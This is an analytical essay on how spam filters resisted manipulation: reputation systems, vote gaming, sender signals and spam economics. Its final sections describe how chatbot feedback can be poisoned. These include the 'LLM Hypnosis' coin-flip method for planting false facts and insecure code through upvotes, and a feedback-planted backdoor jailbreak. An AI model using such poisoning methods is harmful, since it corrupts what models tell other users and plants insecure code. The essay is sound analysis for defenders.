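Spammers vary each copy of a message to avoid a match. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one character changes, so every variant would need its own report. A looser fingerprint covers many variants at once but may also match legitimate mail. Cloudmark tested for both problems and used six different fingerprinting methods. They only check whether somebody has already reported a similar message, not whether the wording looks like spam, so the system's accuracy depends on how reliable its reporters are.

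### Trust earned by agreeing

Razor required reporters to identify themselves and kept a record of each one. Prakash described the system in a 2005 interview with the system administrator Robert Haskins (Haskins, in *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash*). Each fingerprint had a confidence value between −100 (legitimate) and 100 (spam), which depended on how many trusted users had reported it and how trusted those users were. Users could also lower the value by declaring that a message was not spam.

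Once the trusted reporters largely agree about a fingerprint, the system gives a trust point to a few of the people who reported it and takes one or more points from some of those who disagreed. The first trusted reporters were Prakash, some early users and Cloudmark staff. New users who tended to agree with them became trusted, and then helped determine who else would.

Prakash argued that this makes the system harder to game as it grows, because a spammer has to win over more and more trusted users. The spammer also has to become trusted first, by reporting other spam correctly. That takes work, but how much depends on how quickly the system grants trust, and Cloudmark had published few details.

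The system also rewards agreement, which can differ from accuracy, so the few reporters who recognize a convincing forgery could lose points for doing so.

### A reputation system with published formulas

Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, described a similar system in enough detail to work out what an attack would cost. Every user has a trust level between 0 and 1, and only users above a threshold, θ_trust, count as trusted. The score of a message is the sum of the trust levels of the trusted users who reported it or a near-copy:

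score = trust(u₁) + trust(u₂) + … + trust(uₖ)

The system treats the message as spam once the score passes a second threshold, θ_spam. It then rewards one or more of the first people who reported it. A user whose trust level is T moves to:

T + α(1 − T) after a reward

T − βT after a penalty

Here α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. A reward closes a fraction α of the gap between the user's trust and full trust, and a penalty removes a fraction β of the user's current trust. With α = .1, a new user goes from 0 to .1, then to .19, then to .271. With β = .9, a single penalty takes a user from .9 to .09. The system rewards each user at most once per period, such as a day, but penalizes them every time they mark a message as "not spam" after the system has classified it as spam.

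After n daily rewards and no penalties, a new account has a trust level of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. The number of days it needs to become trusted is therefore:

n ≥ ln(1 − θ_trust) / ln(1 − α)

With α = .1 and a trust threshold of .9, this comes to 21.9, so the attacker has to behave well for 22 days. If the attacker then wants to get a message classified as spam using accounts that have only just become trusted, the number of accounts needed is:

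m ≥ θ_spam / θ_trust

On real data, Zheleva and colleagues used settings that let new accounts gain trust much faster. They set both α and the trust threshold to .3, so an account reaches the threshold with its first reward and passes it with its second. They set θ_spam to 0.2% of the number of trusted users, so a message needed a score of about 70 in their largest pool, which had 34,803 trusted users. The table shows how many accounts an attacker would need at these settings.

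| Rewards per account | Trust level | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | about 232 |
| 2 | .51 | 137 |
| 5 | .83 | 84 |
| 10 | .97 | 72 |

About 232 accounts, or 0.7% of the pool, could thus decide how a message was classified. The score counts only spam reports, so the other trusted users could not outvote them with "not spam" votes. An honest user who voted against the attackers would also lose trust. With β = .5, the setting also used on real data, a user with a trust level of .51 would fall to .255 and lose the right to vote.

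Preparing the accounts would be harder than it looks from the table. The attacker can't see the trust levels or the thresholds, and would have to guess when the accounts were ready. In the experiments on real data, only the first person to report each spam message got a reward, so 232 accounts would each need to be the first to report a different message. But Zheleva and colleagues warn that spammers can arrange this by sending spam to their own accounts and reporting it first. They suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead.

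The attack works best against newsletters and other bulk mail. To block a private message, the attacker would have to report that message or a very similar one, and is unlikely to have a copy. Subscribers who have added a newsletter to their approved senders would still receive it.

A spammer can't use this system to vote spam into the inbox, because it only adds to what the provider's ordinary filter catches, and "not spam" votes don't change a score. But a spammer could make it useless by filling the pool with accounts that behave well and then stop reporting. θ_spam is a percentage of the pool, so it rises with every account that joins. If attackers doubled the pool of 34,803, a message would need a score of 139 instead of 70 to be marked as spam, and the whole score would have to come from the same honest users as before. The operator would need to notice this and lower the percentage.

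### How much spam the trusted users caught

Zheleva and colleagues tested their system on 30 days of spam reports from users of a large email provider, about 1.5 million a day. All the reports concerned spam that the provider's filter had missed or mail that users mistook for spam. An expert at the provider had identified about 800 fingerprints a day as definitely spam. The rest had no reliable labels, so the researchers could not measure how often trusted users would have blocked legitimate mail.

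They began with people who had reported the largest spam campaign of a particular day, had reported promptly in the past and had never made a known mistake. They then used the reputation rules to add users up to the twentieth day, and checked which campaigns the trusted users reported over the next ten days. A pool started from a single day's reporters covered between 5% and 14% of spam campaigns. Combining the pools from twenty different starting days produced the 34,803 users, who together covered 43.8%.

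That is a large share of the spam that a working filter had missed, but it assumes that one trusted user's report is enough to block a campaign. When the researchers required more than one report, which they considered more realistic, coverage fell steeply. Most people rarely report anything. In a sample of 2,715 reliable users, only a few reported spam on most days of the month. The operator therefore has to either require several reports and miss most campaigns, or accept one and let any account that has earned trust block a mailing for everyone.

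The formulas for gaining and losing trust contributed surprisingly little to the result. The twenty starting pools together covered 40.8% of campaigns before the system had added anyone, so most of the benefit came from picking people with good records at the start. Penalties also played little part, because the data came from users who had no reputation to game.

Trusted users also reported faster. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else, and for about a third of the campaigns their average report came at least a day earlier. This result is partly circular, since the researchers had selected trusted users for reporting promptly, but a provider can evidently find people who give early warnings.

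### Attackers who behave well

To see what attackers would do to the system, Zheleva and colleagues simulated 1,000 users. The 15% who were malicious submitted half of all reports. Of their reports, 30% were correct spam reports and 70% were false "not spam" votes, compared with 80% and 20% for honest users. The trust threshold was .9. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the trusted pool that was malicious at the end of the simulation, and the second is the share of all honest users who were in the pool.

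| | β = .1 | β = .5 | β = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = .1 | 2% / 99% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 78% |
| α = .3 | 13% / 100% | 5% / 95% | 4% / 93% |
| α = .5 | 14% / 100% | 10% / 97% | 8% / 96% |

With quick rewards and mild penalties, the system admitted every honest user, but 14% of the pool was malicious, which implies that about 138 of the 150 attackers also got in. Slow rewards and harsh penalties excluded all the attackers, but also shut out 22% of the honest users, who sometimes made mistakes. That loss would matter to a provider that already gets too few reports.

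The strict settings stopped working when the malicious users reported honestly most of the time. When they always reported honestly, they made up nearly 20% of the trusted pool, although they owned only 15% of the accounts. This was possible because honest users occasionally lost trust by making mistakes, and the malicious users made none.

Zheleva and colleagues concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless attackers own most of the accounts. They argued that an account that always reports honestly does no harm, and one that starts to lie soon loses its trust. But the simulated attackers lied at random and at a constant rate. A real attacker could report honestly for 22 days and then lie from every account on the same morning. Any penalties would come after the attack, and the rules penalise only false "not spam" votes, so an account that falsely reports a newsletter as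 spam loses no trust.

A limit of 20% also protects less than it seems to, because with the thresholds used on real data, the attacker needs less than 1% of the pool to get a message blocked.

The settings affect how quickly an attacker who gets caught can recover. At α = .3 and β = .5, an account that falls from .51 to .255 is back above the threshold of .3 after one more reward. At α = .1, β = .9 and a threshold of .9, recovering from the same mistake takes another 21 days of good behaviour. But accounts are cheap to keep, and attackers can use software to wait out the delay.

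### Stolen accounts that voted for spam

Spammers mainly want their own mail in the inbox, so they need "not spam" votes to count. Zheleva and colleagues left these votes out of the score partly because honest users cast so few. The provider they studied received about 30,000 "not spam" votes a day, one for every 50 spam reports. With so few honest votes, a modest number of false ones can make up a large share.

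Large providers did use such votes. Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail counts the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as a domain or an IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet). The counts include users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail turns them into a reputation score and immediately labels mail from sources with very low scores as spam. A false "not spam" vote can therefore help all the mail from the spammer's server, not only the message the spammer voted on.

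Honest "not spam" votes are scarce because, as Taylor and colleagues note, many users rarely check their spam folder. Spammers, however, could create thousands of accounts. Google required new users to prove they were human by reading distorted letters in an image, but spammers passed the images on to people who solved them for pay or who thought they were unlocking another website.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) documented vote gaming in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots, or automated programs, to control large numbers of compromised accounts, which received the spammers' mail and voted "not spam" on it. These votes led the filter to classify spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer.

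A compromised account can be more useful for this than a new one. It may have years of ordinary activity behind it, so the spammer may inherit a good reputation.

Existing methods for finding compromised webmail accounts looked for ones that sent spam, so they missed accounts that only voted. A single vote from such an account doesn't look suspicious either, since honest users also mark mail in their spam folder as legitimate and are sometimes wrong.

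The accounts can be detected by their behavior as a group. In the dissertation *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran (2011) observed that a bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network. Honest users make their mistakes on different messages at different times, whereas a spammer needs many votes for the same mail. The researchers therefore sorted accounts into groups that behave alike, using a clustering method that could handle the enormous number of votes. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and was nearly 10 times more effective than the clustering methods designed for bots that send spam.

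The word "potentially" matters because nobody could check with a million account holders. If the false positive rate is the share of honest accounts that the method flagged, the method would also flag 1,700 of every million honest users. Locking that many people out of their email would be a serious problem, but merely ignoring their votes would do little harm.

Attackers can weaken clustering by making their accounts look less alike. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, studied the same problem in product reviews and social-media followers. Fraudsters there added honest reviews and follows to hide the fake ones, and some hijacked real people's accounts, which already had a history of honest activity. A spammer could similarly have each account vote sensibly on other mail, but large numbers of the accounts would still have to vote for the same spam to have any effect.

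### Mass reports at Gmail

The large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter in late 2017 and early 2018 used the same kind of false vote. Bursztein, who worked on Google's anti-abuse systems, attributed them to some of the most advanced spammer groups and wrote that Google saw such attempts regularly. The article doesn't give the number of accounts involved or how much spam got through as a result, so it is good evidence that spammers thought the attack worth trying but little evidence of whether it worked.

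Bursztein recommends three precautions. The first is to limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or IP addresses, either by capping each user's examples or by giving each additional example less weight. Mass voting from one account then has almost no effect, but spammers have a reason to get more accounts. Bursztein describes a lively black market in accounts and IP addresses, and attributes its growth largely to such limits.

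Google's other two precautions come after training. The operator can run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and measure how much their results differ. It can also keep a "golden" collection of attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before release. Neither check requires the operator to work out who cast the false votes. The checks might still miss an attack that shifts the filter a little at each retraining, or one that affects only a type of message missing from the collection.

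People also use false reports to attack legitimate content, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, a group from the internet forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. On a black-market forum, someone discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Bursztein therefore advises against letting reports alone trigger a penalty.

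Operators also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from false votes arranged them. Google had seen attackers give fake approval to innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. If a provider automatically blocked every sender with suspicious "not spam" votes, spammers could get any sender blocked.

### Asking instead of waiting for reports

Hotmail also collected labels in a way that gave spammers far less choice. Heckerman, who began working on spam filters at Microsoft in 1997, recalls that the company trained its first filter on mail hand-labelled by 20 users, then left the filter unchanged for many months. Once spammers learned which words to avoid, Microsoft needed much more mail, and a continual supply of it.

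*Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite) describes Hotmail's solution. Hotmail randomly selected more than 100,000 users. Every day, it picked one message at random from each of these users' mail and asked them whether it was good mail or spam. It received tens of thousands of answers a day and collected more than two million between April and June 2003.

The main purpose was to get a fair sample. Hulten and colleagues suspected that people are more likely to report spam the more it offends them, which would give a filter trained on reports too much pornography and too little dull advertising. Spam reports also provide no examples of good mail. Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent first filed in 2003, warns that a filter trained only on complaints might block the *New York Times* for everyone because a few subscribers forgot they had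 signed up.

The system in the patent also chooses messages before the existing filter has removed any, so it may ask a user about a message that would otherwise have gone to the spam folder. This reveals legitimate mail that the filter blocks, even if nobody opens that folder.

Random selection also limits false votes. Suppose a spammer controls 10,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts. With ordinary buttons, three "not spam" votes from each account would match the 30,000 that honest users cast in a day at the provider in Zheleva's study. With a random panel of 100,000 users, the spammer would have about ten accounts on it on average, each with one vote per day. The spammer's share of the votes would then roughly match their share of the accounts, which could still be large if they had hijacked millions of them.

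The spammer might also try to influence which messages the system selects. The patent describes someone who opens an account, sends it millions of spam messages and labels them all as good. To prevent this, the system limits how many messages it selects from one user, for example to one in ten and no more than one every two hours. The patent also suggests polling only paying customers, to make each false vote more expensive.

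It proposes several checks on the people who answer. One is to train a filter on the votes of 90% of users, run it on the mail of the other 10%, and look for people who often disagree with it. Another is to send users messages whose correct label is known. Both should catch careless users, but they are weaker against a spammer, who can answer honestly except about their own campaign. The first may also flag people who have unusual tastes in newsletters.

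Microsoft's patent describes a spammer who exploits trust in the same patient way, sending small amounts of good mail from an IP address until the system trusts it and then switching to spam. To catch this, the system checks for sudden changes. If far more mail than usual arrives with a feature that normally indicates good mail, the system holds the messages and polls a few users about them before delivering the rest. A patent lists what its owner might do, so Hotmail may not have used all of these checks.

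The panel supplemented the spam button. Under the patent, the button's reports would still count but carry less weight, since they may be biased or dishonest and can only concern mail that the filter let through. ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules* reports that members joined the panel only after Hotmail contacted them, and that Microsoft combined their answers with other information. Adobe's *Microsoft (Hotmail, Outlook, Windows Live, etc.)*, a guide for companies that send bulk mail, lists the panel alongside complaints, the sender's reputation and whether recipients engage with the mail.

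Hotmail's users could decline the invitation or ignore the questions. Many must have done so, since a panel of more than 100,000 users gave only tens of thousands of answers a day.

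## Why did spam become manageable although no filter was ever secure?

By 2007 spam made up as much as 80% of all email, up from about 10% in 1998, yet only a small fraction of it reached inboxes. Filters had improved, but spammers had found ways around every kind. One explanation is that providers stopped relying on a message's text alone and also judged who was sending it and how, while others went after the computers and bank accounts that spammers needed. Spammers can change words for almost nothing, but replacing computers, accounts and banks takes money and time.

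### Judging the sender

When a computer connects to a mail server to deliver a message, the server sees the computer's IP address. The server can look up that address in a blacklist, a shared list of addresses known to send spam, and refuse the connection before any of the text arrives.

Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, argued for using more evidence of this kind, because a spammer can reword a message for each recipient but has far less freedom to change internet provider, address range or botnet (a network of hijacked computers). They also found that blacklists, which record past offenders, are little use against computers that send a few messages and disappear. Over 18 months they collected more than 10 million spam messages at one domain. Most of the bots sent that domain fewer than 100 messages each, and about three-quarters were active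 for less than two minutes.

In *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* (2007), Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala measured how much spam blacklists missed. They set up two spam traps, which are domains with essentially no real users, so nearly everything sent there is spam. Addresses that neither of two leading blacklists had listed sent 35% of the spam received at one trap and 10% of the spam received at the other.

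Their behaviour-based alternative, SpamTracker, recorded which domains each address mailed within six hours and grouped addresses with similar targets. A new address that mailed the same set of domains as known spammers got a high spam score, even if nobody had complained about it.

SpamTracker's results were modest. It gave a high score to 65 of 620 messages that a mail provider had accepted and a blacklist later identified as spam. Ramachandran and colleagues could not calculate a firm false positive rate, because about 15% of the mail the provider accepted was spam.

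### Thirteen signals that contain no words

Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009), combined thirteen signals. Five are available from the first packet of data a sender transmits, together with records of other senders:

- which network the sender belongs to
- how close its address is to those of other mail senders
- how far it is from the recipient
- the time of day
- whether it accepts connections as a real mail server would

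The other signals describe message length and the number of recipients, including averages over the previous 24 hours. The researchers tested SNARE on logs from the security company McAfee, which covered about 25 million messages a day in late 2007. They set the threshold to catch 70% of spam, about as much as blacklists caught, and measured how much legitimate mail SNARE blocked.

| Information used | Legitimate mail blocked |
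|---|---|
| Sender's network only | 0.76% |
| All five first-packet signals | 0.44% |
| Also the message's length and number of recipients | 0.29% |
| Also the sender's previous 24 hours | 0.20% |
| All signals, for addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

SNARE did remarkably well for a system that read no text, but the last row shows a serious flaw. An honest organisation with a new mail server would have lost about one message in nineteen.

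SNARE also learned which senders to distrust from labels that relied partly on message text. The labels came from McAfee's existing system, which combined manual classification with filters that examined message contents.

Hao and colleagues admitted that a spammer could fake all of these signals to some degree, but argued that doing so would make the botnet less useful, a drawback that good-word attacks don't have. To imitate the short distances that legitimate mail usually travels, each bot would have to send mail only to people nearby. To avoid crowding an address range, the spammer would have to use fewer bots in it. Bots send mail when their owners have the computers switched on, so matching the daily rhythm of legitimate mail would mean sending less in the evening.

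This argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The spammers in the logs weren't trying to evade SNARE.

### Two years at one institute

Ouyang, Ray and colleagues gave these signals a harder test in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*. They used mail sent to the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, California, for one week a month from May 2009 to April 2011. They dropped some of SNARE's signals and added others, such as the sender's operating system and the timing of its connection. They also trained new classifiers each month.

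The institute's blacklists had already removed the easiest spam. With thresholds set to block 0.2% of legitimate mail, the network signals caught 12.5% to 41% of the remaining spam each month up to August 2010. From September they caught 72% to 77%.

The jump came mostly from a change in the spam rather than from better classifiers. At about that time, law enforcement and others shut down several botnets, and the spam reaching the institute fell from 149,000 messages in July's sample to 86,000 in September's. The blacklists' share of the spam caught also fell, from 80% to 47%. Nearly three-quarters of the spam that got past them now came from Germany, so distance from California became an excellent clue. Classifiers trained before the change did very badly after it.

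The two methods together were steadier than either alone. When the blacklists were followed by a check that used only signals from the first packet, they stopped 82% of spam in July, 68% in August and 85% in September. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that network signals were not accurate enough to classify every message, and assumed that a text filter would always have to check the rest.

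The network signals did reduce that filter's workload. In one trial, they were enough to classify about a quarter of 41,000 messages, which cut total processing time by around a fifth with three of the four text filters tested.

### Proving which domain sent a message

Email lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now limit this, including SPF (Sender Policy Framework) and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the recipient's server checks against a key the domain publishes.

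Neither standard requires the domain it checks to match the one in the "From" line. DMARC adds this requirement and lets a domain's owner ask other providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

These standards establish who a sender is, but not whether the sender is honest. Ramachandran and colleagues noted that SPF and an early form of DKIM don't help a recipient judge a sender with no reputation. A thief can register a domain that resembles a bank's and pass all three checks. When a related standard, Sender ID, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did.

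Authentication is still useful because it lets mail providers tie a reputation to a verified sender. An honest company can change servers and keep its good reputation, and a spammer can't take advantage of that reputation just by typing the company's name as the sender.

Large providers have since begun requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three standards, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of delivered messages. Google applies these rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer mail services in 2025.

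Under the complaint limit, each click on the spam button counts directly against the sender. The clicks are still ambiguous, since a complaint from a bored newsletter subscriber counts as much as one from the target of a fraud.

### How little a spam message earned

In 2008 researchers infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, to measure how much money spam earned. Storm's controllers passed instructions to its bots through intermediate computers, and the researchers ran eight of those computers. They changed the links in some of the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

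Over 26 days, the bots tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements through these computers. Receiving mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The rest failed for reasons such as a nonexistent address or a server that had blacklisted the bot. The advertisements led to 10,522 visits to the copied shop and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages the bots tried to send. Graham had guessed that spam got at most 15 responses per million.

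The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. An online pharmacy typically paid a commission of up to half, leaving the spammer about $3.90. But hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost nearly $80 per million messages, about twenty times as much.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, and the researchers suspected that its operators were advertising for themselves and so avoided the hire charge. They estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy sales, before deducting the pharmacy's share and other costs. These conclusions rest on 28 orders from one campaign, and the researchers warned against applying the rate to other spam.

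The calculation helps explain how an insecure filter can still be effective. A campaign is profitable only if:

share delivered × sales per delivered message × income per sale > cost per message sent

A filter that stops 99% of a spam campaign fails as a security barrier, because one message in a hundred still gets through, but it cuts the spammer's income by 99%. Blacklists and account closures also raise the spammer's costs. The spammer can respond by sending more, which may be why spam's share of email kept growing while filters improved. Sending more is profitable only as long as each additional message earns more than it costs.

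### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of their business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, followed the links and identified the sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the payments.

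Some of the other services were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand.

Banks were much scarcer, and just three handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept merchants who advertised through spam. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found only one new bank.

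Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks used by sellers of spam-advertised goods. Investigators could identify a new bank with a few test purchases, faster than the sellers could open another account. This would give defenders the advantage that spammers usually have.

Later test purchases, made over about two years, showed that pressure on banks could work. When brand owners complained to the card networks about particular merchant accounts, nearly all of those accounts went out of use within a month. One pharmacy business lost two accounts, opened two more at the same banks, lost those too, and moved to two banks in China.

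Software sellers also had to find new banks in late 2011, after a manufacturer's campaign of complaints. But a banking crisis affected one of their Latvian banks at about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause. These purchases were a measure of disrupted payments, and didn't show how much less spam people received.

A similar approach raised the price of the accounts that spammers use to send mail and cast false votes. Google (2015) reported that studying how criminals registered accounts in bulk had helped it raise the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40%. This is Google's own figure, and a determined spammer could still pay the higher price.

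### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a *Washington Post* investigation. Six major botnets got their instructions from computers there, and their bots stopped sending spam.

In *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, Hines (2009) put the worldwide drop in spam after the McColo shutdown at 50–75%, but wrote on 7 February 2009 that such gains didn't seem to last long. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) confirms that spam volume returned to its earlier level, so the drop lasted months at most.

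*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined mail to a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, blacklists and other simple checks stopped between 32% and 56% of each day's spam, leaving the rest for the text filter to catch. Afterwards, the spam blocked by blacklists fell by even more than total spam did. Messages rejected because they were addressed to nonexistent users dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

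The spam that reached the text filter also fell sharply, and the simple checks together still stopped about 43% of the total. But because blacklists had become less useful, a provider that relied on them alone would have seen a smaller percentage drop in spam than one that also used a text filter. The 2010 shutdowns had a similar effect in Berkeley, where blacklists caught a smaller share of the remaining spam.

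### When rewriting costs almost nothing

Language models can now easily do the rewriting that Graham had thought too much work for most spammers, and can write a different version for every recipient. This weakens filters that look for suspicious words or near-copies of reported spam. The neural networks that large providers now use in their text filters can take context into account and cope better with odd spellings, but a well-written fraudulent message may contain nothing odd.

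AI-written text could also weaken some of the evidence that doesn't depend on a message's wording. The average length of a sender's recent messages was SNARE's second most important signal, because spammers used templates, so their messages varied less in length than legitimate mail. A language model can easily vary the length, but anyone who needs to send millions of advertisements still bears the cost of getting a trusted domain, a new address range or a willing bank, which the model can't supply.

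Targeted fraud avoids most of these costs. Suppose a thief takes over a supplier's email account and asks a customer to pay the next invoice into a different bank account. The message comes from the right server, has a valid signature and benefits from the supplier's good reputation. One success may bring in more than Storm's 28 orders did, and the thief needs no card payments. Hao and colleagues reported a related problem in 2009. Large mail providers had told them that spammers were increasingly sending from webmail accounts, whose servers also carry large amounts of legitimate mail.

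Businesses still lose billions of dollars a year to fraud of this kind. Spam has become manageable mainly in that advertisements no longer bury people's ordinary mail.

### How much credit each explanation deserves

Providers' reported success rates are hard to check. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but outsiders can't count what it misses. The Storm researchers ran a small independent test by adding their own accounts to the botnet's mailing lists. Gmail delivered about one pharmacy message in 15,000 to the inbox, Yahoo delivered one in 58,000 and Hotmail delivered none. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through one in 760. The big providers were evidently very good at stopping this campaign, though it came from a well-known botnet.

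The same study found many smaller domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Someone who moved from one of these to Gmail would have seen far less spam even if no filter had improved. Some of the improvement users noticed may therefore have come from email moving to a few large companies.

Concentration also makes sender reputation work better. SNARE pooled data from about 2,500 McAfee devices around the world and caught 70% of spam. Ouyang and colleagues tried first-packet signals on all of one institute's mail, including the mail its blacklists had blocked, and caught between 29% and 81% of spam, depending on the month, at the same false positive rate. They also found that a single institute received too little mail to build a reliable record of which networks send spam. Better reputation data and bigger providers therefore partly overlap as explanations.

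Sender checks did not replace text filters. The British provider's text filter still had to catch around half the spam. Botnet shutdowns alone can't explain the lasting improvement, because spam came back within months of McColo's shutdown.

Dividing the credit between sender checks, such as blacklists, and text filters is harder. Blacklists act first, so they get credit for every message that both methods would have stopped. In Berkeley, blacklists stopped 80% of the spam in July 2010, but nobody can tell how much of it a text filter would have caught, because the server refused those messages before their text arrived.

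## Can outsiders corrupt a language model through its feedback?

If a developer trains a chatbot on users' votes, someone may need only one ordinary account to change what it tells other people, whereas a spammer needs many computers or accounts. Contractors who rate answers and companies that supply training data have even more influence. Visitors to public leaderboards can change which model looks best by voting, but they can't retrain it.

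### Getting the model to write the lie

A spammer who poisons a filter writes the poisoned mail, but a chatbot user only votes on answers the model writes. Many developers therefore saw users' votes as a low-risk source of training data. They also expected one person's false votes to be outweighed by everyone else's.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way around the first obstacle. In *LLM Hypnosis*, they invented an animal called a wag. Their attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and say "Wag is an animal from the jungle in Africa and likes eating apples" if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker votes the first reply up and the second down. The developer's records now contain a false answer that the model itself wrote and a user apparently liked.

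The coin matters because votes can only reinforce a reply the model sometimes gives. If the model never gave the false reply, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, upvotes would change little. GPT-5 gave the false reply in 43% of trials, so an attacker who wanted 200 upvoted falsehoods would have to send about 465 prompts.

Hillel and colleagues then simulated the developer's side. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with a method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from up and down votes without a separate reward model. In simplified form, KTO minimises the average of:

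1 − σ(v × β × [r − z])

Here v is +1 for an up vote and −1 for a down vote, and r is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. The term z is the model's overall drift from its starting point, β again controls how strongly training holds the model near that point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An up vote rewards the model for making an answer more probable, and a down vote rewards it for making the answer less probable, whether or not the answer is true.

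### What 200 poisoned examples did

The main training sets had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model without mentioning a coin. Some questions offered a choice between a true and a false statement, and others were open-ended, such as "What is a Wag?"

| What the attacker planted | False or insecure option chosen, out of two | Open questions |
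|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 65%, up from 5% | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| Fake financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% of programs insecure |

The 65% came from prompts that ended with the question "What is a Wag?" after the coin-flip instructions. Without that question the figure was 51%. Adding it probably helped the model connect the false reply with the question that other users would ask.

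The fake news included a claim that the S&P 500 share index fell 9% in one day. The insecure code disabled the check of a website's security certificate, which could let an eavesdropper intercept the data. The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who relied on such exams would not have noticed the corruption.

The planted facts spread less far than the first column suggests. When the researchers asked open questions, the model went back to its earlier answers, even after training on 5,000 examples of which 2,000 were poisoned. Poisoned content reached 16% of the answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Open questions are the more relevant test because most people ask chatbots that kind of question.

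The code attack is more worrying, because it worked when the model was writing programs from scratch. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than making it accept a fact that contradicts what it learned earlier. The 53% on two-choice questions is less informative, since guessing would give about 50%.

### Does a bigger crowd drown out the attacker?

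A large chatbot service could collect far more than 2,000 votes, so it matters whether an attacker needs a fixed share of them or a fixed number. In the fake-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. With 10,000 ordinary examples added, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number matters more than the share. They suspect that ordinary votes do little to cancel the false ones because the two concern different subjects.

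Spam filters have a similar weakness, since a dictionary attack does the most harm to words that rarely appear in legitimate mail. So the result for wags should carry over to a larger service better than the result for the S&P 500, because nobody but the attacker is voting on wags, while many people ask about the stock market and some would vote down a false report of a crash. The experiment did not simulate these opposing votes.

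The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues repeated the test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. They called the effects comparable, but the figures they report look much weaker, at 11% for the two-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

The study also differed from a real service in other ways. The researchers assembled the voting records themselves and trained small open models, mainly one with 7 billion parameters. A company might discard repetitive prompts, limit how many votes it uses from one account, or not train on individual votes at all. The researchers also did not test whether later rounds of training on honest votes would remove the planted claims.

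The attack and the vote gaming at webmail providers require similar access. The spammers voted on mail they had written, so they did not need the coin trick. But they needed many accounts to outweigh other users, whereas the MIT result suggests that one person could be enough to corrupt a model on an obscure subject.

The chatbot attack is easier to spot in the training data than a focused attack on a spam filter, whose messages can look like ordinary junk. Hundreds of prompts about coins, all containing the same unlikely claim, would stand out to anyone who looked. Varying the instructions, as the researchers did in some tests, would hide the pattern of coin prompts, but the repeated claim would still be visible. The damage is harder to find once the developer has trained on the votes, because only people who ask about the targeted subject will see it.

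### Raters and suppliers who poison the comparisons

Earlier research mostly gave the attacker more control. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr described a backdoor planted through poisoned human feedback. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Theirs was a "universal jailbreak", in which the trigger switches off the model's safety training in general.

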